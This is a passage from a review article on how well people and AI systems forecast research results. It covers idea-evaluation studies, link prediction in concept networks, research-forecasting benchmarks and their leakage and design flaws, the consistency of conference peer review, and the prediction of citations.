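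The ratings from before the ideas were carried out came from an earlier study by the same group, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Reviewers in that study found the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The table gives the average ratings, out of 10, of the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas that the researchers carried out.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
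|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, almost all of them considered how well it performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked. The researchers replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic scoring in six of the AI projects, but leaving out those projects does not change the result.

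Within each group, an idea's overall rating before the work was almost unrelated to its rating afterwards, with a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. This matters more than the averages to anyone choosing between proposals. The AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects (a correlation of −0.32). Groups of 19 and 24 are too small to rule out a moderate positive relationship, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. The AI system is long out of date, but the reviewers were human experts, and there is no obvious reason to think reviewers today are better at judging ideas in advance.

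### Whether explanations help

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanations AI research agents write for their experiments improve forecasts of the results. For 336 planned experiments, a language model predicted how much a change would affect the result, without access to the outcome. It made some predictions from a description of the experiment alone, some with an explanation written for that experiment, and some with an explanation from a different experiment.

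In 72 experiments on predicting the biological activity of chemicals, explanations barely changed the forecaster's accuracy. The average error was 0.0206 with no explanation, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. But the explanations did make the forecaster more consistent. Two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64.5% less with the right explanation and 59.1% less with a borrowed one. In these experiments, closer agreement between repeated forecasts was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy.

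In another set of experiments, the agents stated a direction 111 times in their explanations and were right 65 times. They would have been right 64 times if they had always predicted an improvement.

The forecaster did benefit from good information. In a separate test, Ning and colleagues gave it a true note about the mathematical pattern behind the data, and its average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. A false note raised the error to 8.2 points. The agents' own explanations probably failed to help because they contained little that the forecaster could not already infer. Mule and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a model to give reasons for its choices. One version began to justify its answers by saying that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

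### What a weak predictor is worth

An accuracy of 64% can still save a laboratory a lot of money. If it can run only one idea from each of 100 pairs, choosing at random would pick the better idea about 50 times, and following the predictor would pick it about 64 times. The benefit is larger if the predictor's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, as they were in the leaderboard study, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal ideas makes little difference.

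The same predictor can also choose from a longer list. Bansal and colleagues point out that if predictions and results follow a bell curve, the top-ranked idea achieves on average a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. On the same assumption, the accuracy on pairs is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 64% corresponds to a √R² of about 0.43. The best of ten ideas is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the predictor's choice among ten would average about 0.43 × 1.54 ≈ 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. A random choice would average the mean itself.

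In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) directly measured the benefit of picking the better idea. At each step, their research agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament to decide which one to run. The agent spent 24 hours on each of 20 tasks, and a score of 1 meant matching the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
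|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model also ran five-minute pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| The agent ran every candidate and kept the best, with the extra computation free | 0.748 |

Reading alone therefore captured about 40% of the possible gain, and pilot experiments captured about 70%. With either method, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what random choice achieved in 24. The improvement over random choice was barely statistically significant.

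Pilot experiments also helped in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of ideas. Models that only read the ideas were right 65–69% of the time, a five-minute pilot raised this to 78.5%, and a four-hour pilot raised it to 84.0%. A laboratory may therefore gain more from a few minutes of testing than from a model that is better at judging ideas by reading them. But one chip could finish each of these tasks within a day, and a small pilot can favour the wrong idea when the method is meant for the largest models.

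A few ideas, such as the transformer, have been worth far more than the rest, which the bell-curve calculation also fails to account for. A laboratory that always dropped the idea the predictor ranked lower in each pair would discard 36% of breakthroughs, even if the predictor were as accurate on them as on ordinary ideas. It would probably be less accurate on breakthroughs, because it learned from ordinary ideas. Running a few of the rejected ideas anyway would limit the loss and show how often the predictor is wrong.

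### Ideas that nobody has proposed

In all of these experiments, somebody had already written down both ideas. Even a perfect predictor could not have chosen the transformer in 2016, because it was not among the candidates. If all the candidates are poor, the predictor will choose the best of them, and its accuracy on pairs does not show that something much better is missing. Forecasting ideas that nobody has written down is a different task, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) leaves open whether models can do it with any precision.

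AI systems can propose research ideas as well as rank them, but so far they mostly propose ideas that other people would have had. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small experiments, predict the outcomes and rank the experiments. Another AI system then attempted every experiment. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the base rate. In 38% of cases, the experiment that a model ranked first out of five was the one AI judges later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the model had written first worked about as well.

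Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44% matched lists of obvious next steps that the models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment.

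## Tests of predicting what the field will study next

If a few recent papers make many follow-up experiments obvious, a program that reads the literature should be able to predict some of what researchers will do next. To test this, researchers give a program only the papers published before a chosen date and compare its predictions with the papers published later. A prediction usually counts as correct if somebody worked on the topic, whether or not the work succeeded or mattered.

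### Predicting new combinations of concepts

*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), an influential early attempt, represents AI research as a network of concepts. It takes about 64,700 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020, and links two concepts if any title or abstract mentions both. The task, called link prediction, is to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they are to gain a link within one, three or five years.

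Some of the ranking methods are very simple. Suppose a network has five concepts and these five links: attention–LSTM, attention–translation, LSTM–translation, translation–convolution and convolution–image recognition. Five pairs remain unlinked. One method counts the neighbours that two concepts share, and another multiplies their numbers of links, because popular concepts tend to attract new ones:

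$$s_{\text{shared}}(i,j) = |\Gamma(i) \cap \Gamma(j)|, \qquad s_{\text{popular}}(i,j) = k_i \, k_j$$

Here Γ(*i*) is the set of concepts linked to concept *i*, and *k* is the number of links a concept has.

| Unlinked pair | Shared neighbours | Product of links |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, convolution | 1 (translation) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| LSTM, convolution | 1 (translation) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Translation, image recognition | 1 (convolution) | 3 × 1 = 3 |
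| Attention, image recognition | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| LSTM, image recognition | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Both methods ranked the pairing of attention and image recognition joint last, although transformers for images became one of the most influential ideas of the early 2020s. The network is invented, but real link prediction also favors pairs of concepts that are already close together. Krenn and colleagues note that scientists mostly stay near their existing topics, although unexpected combinations of distant fields often have more impact.

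One study compared ten methods of predicting new links in a network of research concepts. The best ones fed hand-chosen features, such as shared neighbours and numbers of links, into a machine learning model. These beat systems that learned their own features from the network, including one built on a transformer. Even counting shared neighbours, which involves no learning, came close to the best learning-based methods. This goes against Sutton's bitter lesson, at least for a network of this size.

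The best method ranked a pair that later gained a link above one that did not up to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. For pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers, the figure was above 99.5%. Even with scores this high, many of the top-ranked pairs can be wrong, because only 1–3% of all pairs gained a link. Suppose 2% do, and the scores of pairs that do and don't gain a link follow bell curves of equal width. At the 93% level, about 43% of the pairs in the top 2% of the ranking will then gain a link, which is about 20 times better than picking pairs at random.

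Even a correctly predicted link can give little information about where research is heading. Some of the most connected concepts in the network, such as "real world" and "experimental result", are not research topics. A link also shows only that two concepts appeared together, not what researchers did with them. Researchers had linked attention with translation years before "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, so that paper would not have created a new link between the two, even though it changed the field.

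The method's biggest limitation is that it can only recombine concepts already in the network. Krenn and colleagues list generating new concepts as an open problem, and add that their predictions do not measure importance. A follow-up, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), tries to predict which new pairs of concepts will attract citations.

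### Right, or specific

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* uses a benchmark called IdeaForecastBench to test whether language models can predict the ideas in future papers. A model reads the papers on one of 52 machine learning topics up to a cutoff date and proposes five ideas, each with a problem and a method. Twelve monthly cutoffs for each topic give 624 test episodes. For each idea, a search finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months, and a second language model judges whether any of them tackles nearly the same problem in nearly the same way.

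The models did better when they summarised the literature first. GPT-4.1 produced at least one matching idea in 48.7% of episodes when working from up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 75.6% when working from a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 recent papers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the share rose from 57.1% to 94.9%. Part of the gain may come from covering more papers rather than from summarising them.

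The small model probably did better than GPT-4.1 because its ideas were broader, not because it understood the field better. Another language model, which saw no later papers, rated the breadth of a sample of ideas from 0 to 12. Qwen2.5-7B's summary-based ideas averaged 6.6, and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across all the rated ideas, 41% of those in the broadest group had a match, compared with 21% in the narrowest.

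A little arithmetic shows how much breadth can matter. If each of *n* new papers has an independent chance *q* of matching an idea, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The average episode had 313 later papers. An idea broad enough to match 1% of such papers would match at least one of the 313 about 96% of the time. A narrower idea that matches 0.1% of such papers would do so 27% of the time, but five such ideas would give a 79% chance of at least one match. GPT-4.1's results with summaries were similar, since 30% of its ideas matched a later paper and 76% of episodes had at least one match. A high score on a busy topic therefore doesn't require much foresight.

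A forecaster can always raise the chance of being right by giving less detail, a trade-off Rescher described. Requiring a closer match doesn't remove the problem, because a later paper can fit a vague idea perfectly. Under the benchmark's stricter matching rule, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19 percentage points to 16. It would help to compare each idea with papers from before the cutoff as well. If an idea fits five old papers and one new one, the forecaster has predicted only that researchers would continue their existing work.

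People also find it hard to judge whether an idea matches a paper. In an earlier study with the same kind of idea–paper pairs, eight human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How much of the answer the model is given

Forecasts also look better when the question supplies part of the answer. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built seven tasks from 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. The table covers all of them except predicting citations. Three tasks are scored by R-precision. If a paper has three correct answers, for example, this is the share of the program's top three guesses that are right.

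| What the program predicts | Measure | Simple method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper's title and abstract, given the earlier work that influenced it most | Similarity, 1 to 10 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| A paper's other authors, given the first | R-precision | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| The earlier work that will influence a paper most, given its authors | R-precision | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Which earlier papers will influence later work together with a given new paper | R-precision | 0.16 | 0.19 |
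| Change in a topic's share of all papers | R² | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Change in the share of papers covering a pair of topics | R² | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The simple method in the first row submits one of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random, as its prediction of the new paper. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search the older literature, scored only 1.6 points more. Occasionally its prediction was very close. A paper from September 2025 found a direction in a language model's internal activity that shows whether a question can be answered, and the agent scored 9 out of 10 for proposing almost the same thing. But its list of influential papers already included datasets of unanswerable questions and a study of how models represent truth along such directions.

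Choosing those papers is much harder (third row). Even when given the authors' names, the best program got only about 7% of its top guesses right, though it had to choose from a huge number of earlier papers. Identifying which earlier results a team will combine is a large part of forecasting its work.

Topic trends are closest to what a funder would want to know, but the best methods tested explained less than a fifth of the variation in how topics grew or shrank over a year. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on these two tasks, such as continuing the past trend, so better ones may exist.

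They also chained several programs together to generate a year of imaginary AI papers. These papers were less varied than the real ones from that year, and as the simulation went on, they increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers. The research agents in Kanke's experiment similarly kept proposing the same next steps.

### Relevant evidence, wrong conclusion

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on the kinds of decisions a laboratory usually needs to make. In each of its 500 tasks, a system must predict which research direction will gain momentum, identify the bottleneck holding an area back, rank a team's options, or choose a conference that suits a project. The systems could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, which was set in late 2025 or soon after.

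Agents that searched these papers did little better than models answering from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with later developments, four language models scored between 0.59 and 0.63 on their own, and the best agent built on each scored between 0.64 and 0.66. A program trained on human ratings also scored the agents' reports as more persuasive. For GPT-5.2, the persuasiveness score rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.75.

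The agents often found relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One agent, asked to rank research options, put the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act through a body, such as robots) last because the tools were immature. The reference answer put it first for the same reason, since the lack of good evaluation was holding the area back. Checking the citations in the agent's report would not have revealed the mistake. The report scored 0.89 for how well the evidence supported it but only 0.20 for agreement with later developments.

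Tian and colleagues call this drift between evidence and decision, and found that answers with more drift agreed less with later developments. Part of that relationship comes from how they measured drift, which was by comparing answers with the reference decision. Their experiment provides better evidence. When they made agents check for errors such as confusing a symptom with a cause, agreement with later developments rose slightly, by 0.028.

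### Whether, how and when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of sciences. Its benchmark, CUSP, has 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, mostly results from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of popular AI papers. Models are tested on predicting whether a result will appear by a certain date, choosing the method behind it from four options, proposing a method themselves, and predicting the month in which the result will appear.

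GPT-5.4 chose the right method for 79.2% of the events after its training cutoff, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It scored 49.1% on predicting whether an advance would occur, no better than chance. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals averaged 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the real one. The median date it predicted was 6.5 months too late.

The yes-or-no questions are too flawed to support what these results seem to show, that AI can identify how an advance could happen but cannot predict whether it will. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a question about the published result, with the answer "yes", and another about an altered version that the abstract did not support, with the answer "no". But a claim can be missing from one abstract and still be true. For example, one abstract reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts.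 The altered question was whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The benchmark's answer is "no", although the abstract gives no size limit.

If this test is sound, a model that can look up the results should do very well on it. With unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 chose the right method 95.6% of the time, but got only 59.9% on the yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was about 0.02 on the real claims and 0.5 on the altered ones, so nearly all its errors came from accepting altered claims. GPT-4o reached 77.9% with search, which suggests that many of the questions can be answered by searching. Still, GPT-5.4 without search scored about 50% even on events from before its training cutoff, so the questions are a poor measure of its foresight.

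Wu and colleagues also report that the models did worse than always answering "no", which would be right 57% of the time. This comparison mixes two scoring methods. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on real claims and its accuracy on altered claims, and always answering "no" would score 50% on that measure.

The multiple-choice questions may be too easy. The correct option comes from a real paper and a language model wrote the others, so a model being tested might recognise the real one by its style. The date questions include only events that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so any event after that must fall within a seven-month window. A forecaster that sensibly spread its guesses over several years would therefore seem to guess too late on average.

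One question avoided this problem because nobody knew the answer yet. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. This agrees with the human forecasters' record of underestimating benchmark scores, but it is only one question.

People did better than GPT-4o when both received the same background material on 100 AI events. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. However, many of the events had already happened, and the study could only ask participants to skip the ones they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. The study didn't compare people with GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models it tested, and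 stronger models have come out since.

### Papers the model has already read

Nearly all of these tests use papers that already exist, which creates a risk of leakage. A model that read a 2025 paper during training can appear to predict it from the literature of 2024. Suppose a model can really predict half of all outcomes and has memorised a fifth of them. It will score

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

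People write more about famous papers, so models are more likely to have learned about them. Leakage therefore probably exaggerates a model's foresight more for important results than for minor ones.

A model may have been trained on later papers even if its search tool excludes them. Testing it only on events after its training cutoff is safer, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer's stated date. A journal article published after the cutoff may also have been online as a draft for months, so Wu and colleagues searched several databases for the earliest date each result was public.

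Tian and colleagues checked 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for the names of things that appeared only after the cutoff. They found 117 suspicious mentions and concluded that none was leakage. This makes the most obvious kind of leakage unlikely, but leaked information about which topics had become popular could still affect answers that don't name any paper.

A sharp fall in accuracy after the training cutoff would suggest that a model's score depended on recall rather than prediction. GPT-5.4's accuracy at choosing methods was 83.0% for events before its cutoff and 79.2% for those after it, so recall does not seem to explain much of that score. In IdeaForecastBench, Qwen3.5 probably had more chance than Qwen2.5 to encounter the later papers in training, but its ideas matched them less often.

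A question can also hint at its answer. Wu and colleagues removed newly invented names from their questions, but a very specific question still suggests that somebody found the result. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a question about an unusual type of opioid because such a narrow claim seemed unlikely to come true. That is sensible reasoning about the world, but a model that had worked out how the test was made would have answered "yes".

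### Why AI does better on world events

The surest protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI cites this as a strength of ForecastBench, a continuously updated test with questions drawn from prediction markets and databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning.

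The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy market prices. Both objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome.

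*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus' FutureEval tournament. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

The contrast with CUSP arises partly because the tests differ. Tournament questions are checked against real events, while many of CUSP's "no" answers rest on a single abstract. Tournament systems are also built for forecasting, whereas the main CUSP results come from ordinary models without search. But search alone does not seem to close the gap. On 123 events after GPT-5.4's training cutoff, its score on the yes-or-no questions fell from 53% to 49% when it was given a search tool limited to earlier information,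 and its accuracy at choosing methods fell from 82% to 77%.

Forecasters also tend to have more data about world events than about machine learning research. For a question about inflation or an election, there are past cases, recent figures and often a market price, and an AI system can collect these faster than a person can. For a question about whether a new training method will work, there may be no close precedent, and the best evidence may be inside a company.

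Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead over bots tends to be larger on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions. Describing next year's research is much more open-ended than any of these.

Finally, matching human forecasters is a lower standard on questions that people forecast badly. A system that only matched superforecasters would have given AI's olympiad gold in 2025 as low a probability as they did. A tournament in which AI systems and machine learning researchers answered the same unresolved questions about research would test both more fairly. Entrants could predict which of several named methods will hold a record in six months, or how many papers will use each one.

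## Studies of how well anyone predicts which results will matter

A program can correctly predict that researchers will study a topic without predicting whether anything important will come of it. Most tests of people's ability to judge importance compare reviewers' or authors' ratings of finished papers with later citations.

### Three meanings of "interesting"

A result can be interesting because it surprises experts, because other researchers build on it, or because it changes what people do in practice. It can have one of these effects without the others. A new benchmark can attract thousands of citations without surprising anyone, and a company can adopt a better training method that it never publishes.

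To measure surprise, experts' probabilities have to be recorded before they know the result. Citations are the usual measure of how much researchers build on a paper, though a stricter count would include only later papers that rely on it heavily. Changes in practice are the hardest to measure, because companies often keep their methods secret. When a method is public, researchers can estimate its value by removing it from a model, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer.

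### Why surprises are hard to predict

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave it. This is the log score again, but with logarithms to base 2, so that an outcome with a 50% chance has a surprise of 1 bit. The average surprise over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy of the forecast:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

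If the forecaster is calibrated, the entropy is the amount of surprise to expect. The table shows this calculation for an invented test of a new training method.

| Outcome | Probability | Surprise if it happens (bits) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 70% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Small gain | 25% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Large gain | 5% | 4.32 | 0.22 |
| Expected surprise | | | 1.08 |

Nobody can be surprised by an outcome they expected, although one forecaster may foresee what surprises everyone else. A forecaster who found a good reason to expect a large gain would assign it a higher probability and be less surprised if it happened.

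A forecaster can still expect a surprising result during the year without knowing which test will produce it. If a field runs 50 independent tests like this one, each with a 5% chance of a large gain, the chance of at least one large gain is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Entropy also provides a check for overconfidence. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, so the entropy of their forecast, which is the surprise they should have expected on average, was 0.16 bits. When AI did reach gold, the actual surprise was 5.4 bits. One outcome is weak evidence of overconfidence, but if the average surprise over many separate questions is well above the average entropy, the forecasts were too confident.

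A result can be surprising without mattering. Before a model is trained, everyone would think any particular value of its error, to six decimal places, very unlikely, but nobody cares about the last few digits.

### Reviewers who judge the same papers

Machine learning conferences ask thousands of reviewers every year to judge which papers deserve attention. In 2014 the programme chairs of NIPS (now NeurIPS), Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. One chair had predicted 25% disagreement and the other 20%, so both predictions were fairly close.

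Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. Each committee again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers to highlight with talks and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about one.

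Cortes and Lawrence attribute much of the disagreement to differences of opinion. They split each 2014 score into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, a part for how generous the reviewer was, and a remainder. Apart from generosity, about half of the variation was shared by a paper's reviewers and half was particular to each reviewer. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averages of three reviewers should agree more closely than single reviewers do, and on these figures their correlation would be about 0.75. The share of common judgement is therefore probably below half. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would make their judgements look more widely shared than they were.

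Even if the committees had agreed, that would not have proved them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. They therefore looked up how many citations the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. The table gives the correlations with the logarithm of the citation count.

| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
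|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact (yes or no) | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Selection may explain part of this difference, since nearly all accepted papers had high scores, which left little variation to predict citations with. Similarly, height is a poor guide to success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

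Reviewers did somewhat better when asked directly about impact, but the two committees' impact ratings correlated at only 0.27. Averaging over many more reviewers would remove that noise and raise the correlation with citations from 0.16 to roughly 0.3, which is still low. The best predictor was how confident reviewers felt, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to build on.

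### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors are poor judges of whether their papers will be accepted, even though they know the work better than reviewers do. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021. Although the survey included the recent acceptance rate of about 21%, respondents' median estimate for their own papers was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, while someone who always answered 25% would have scored 0.19. Some authors may have exaggerated their estimates in case their answers leaked to reviewers.

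Asking authors to rank their own papers against each other removes the effect of general optimism about their work. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed 32% of the time.

This much disagreement between co-authors doesn't imply that papers can't be ranked objectively, though Rastogi and colleagues suggest it might. If one paper in each pair is better, and each co-author independently identifies it 80% of the time, they will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. The result is consistent with authors being fairly good at seeing real differences in quality, but also with co-authors sharing the same mistaken tastes, and only later outcomes can distinguish these explanations.

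### When one paper has most of the citations

Citations have a heavy tail, meaning a few papers receive a large share of the total. Suppose ten papers end up with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14 and 455 citations. The average is 50, but nine papers have fewer than 15, and the other has 91% of the total. Two forecasters rank the papers in advance, and a funder backs each forecaster's top three.

| Forecaster's ranking | Rank correlation with the outcome | Citations of the top three |
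|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary papers in the right order, the most cited paper last | 0.45 | 30 of 500 |
| The most cited paper first, the other nine in reverse order | −0.45 | 456 of 500 |

The first forecaster is far better by the usual measure of ranking skill, though the funder would much rather have the second. But the second forecaster was right about only one paper, which could easily be luck.

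In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had authors rank their own submissions to the 2023 ICML conference, then counted citations over 16 months. The 1,527 papers with usable data had an average of 14.7 citations and a median of 4, and the most cited had 979. Papers that their authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, compared with about 11 expected from random rankings.

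Su and colleagues also conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, that conclusion depends on the paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it falls in. Without it, the advantage of authors' rankings disappears. The papers that authors ranked highest average about 24 citations and those they ranked lowest about 14, compared with about 26 and 14 for the papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest.

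The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where their favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their lowest-ranked papers 6.4. Ranking the same authors' papers by review score gave a much smaller gap, with averages of 10.0 and 9.2. Authors may also make their forecasts come true by giving more talks about the papers they like best. Su and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but those adjustments would not account for every kind of promotion.

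### Forecasting citations

Ajith and colleagues tested how well programs can predict an AI paper's first-year citations from its text and its authors' records. The best system was an AI agent that had 12 hours to design and test its own methods. Its ranking of the papers had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ranking, but its predictions were off by an average of 4.3 citations. Predicting zero for every paper would have been off by an average of only 5.8, since that was the average number of citations the test papers received.

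A program that read only the title and abstract ranked papers better than one that used only the records of the authors and the work they cited (0.46 against 0.37). The second program did better at predicting the raw number of citations, where a few very successful papers heavily affect the result (0.36 against 0.29). Reputation may therefore help most in identifying the most successful papers.

Forecasts improve once other researchers have had time to react. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled the citation histories of physics papers. In their model, a paper gains citations faster if it already has many, more slowly as its ideas age, and faster if it has high "fitness", which stands for how novel and important other scientists find it. After *t* years it has

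$$c(t) = 30\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

citations. Here *λ* is the paper's fitness relative to others, *μ* sets how soon the citations come, *σ* sets how long they continue, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The final total is therefore 30(*e*^*λ* − 1), which is 52 for a fitness of 1 and 573 for a fitness of 3. If the estimate of *λ* could be off by 0.5 in either direction, the forecast for the first paper runs from 19 to 104 citations and the forecast for the second from 335 to 963.

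Wang and colleagues fitted the model to each paper's first five years of citations and predicted its total after 30. For papers from the 1960s, 93.5% of the totals fell within the predicted range. That is good calibration, but five years is a long time to wait in machine learning. GPT-3 came out three years after the transformer paper. Early citations predicted the totals of the most cited papers less well, because scientists take longer to accept a discovery that departs from what they believe.

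A funder could bet on people instead of papers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they wrote, from first to last. Physicists' most cited papers tend to come early only because they write more papers then.

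The same study found a stable difference between scientists, called *Q*. A paper's citations in its first ten years equal the author's *Q* multiplied by a luck factor whose distribution is the same for everyone. Past papers therefore help predict who will have a major success, but not when. *Q* measures how other scientists respond to someone's work, so it may partly reflect the prestige of their institution. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to come close together, so their timing is not completely random. A recent success is therefore some evidence that another may follow soon.

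Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn tried to predict the impact of research ideas before anyone had written a paper on them. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, they added citation histories to a network of concepts from 21 million papers and trained a program to predict which new pairs of concepts would attract the most citations. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), they asked more than 100 research-group leaders, mostly from Germany's Max Planck Society, to rate how interesting they found over 4,400 AI-generated ideas, then built models to predict the ratings. Such models could help suggest projects a scientist would like to try, but Si and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think ratings of untested ideas predict how the finished work will turn out.

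### What else arrives

A forecaster can judge a result correctly and still be wrong about its importance, which depends partly on what other people discover. In November 2026 Yupan Liu posted an AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means a kind of quantum protocol is as powerful with two messages as with three or more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory as recently as 2025, yet within days he had to remind himself that it had happened.

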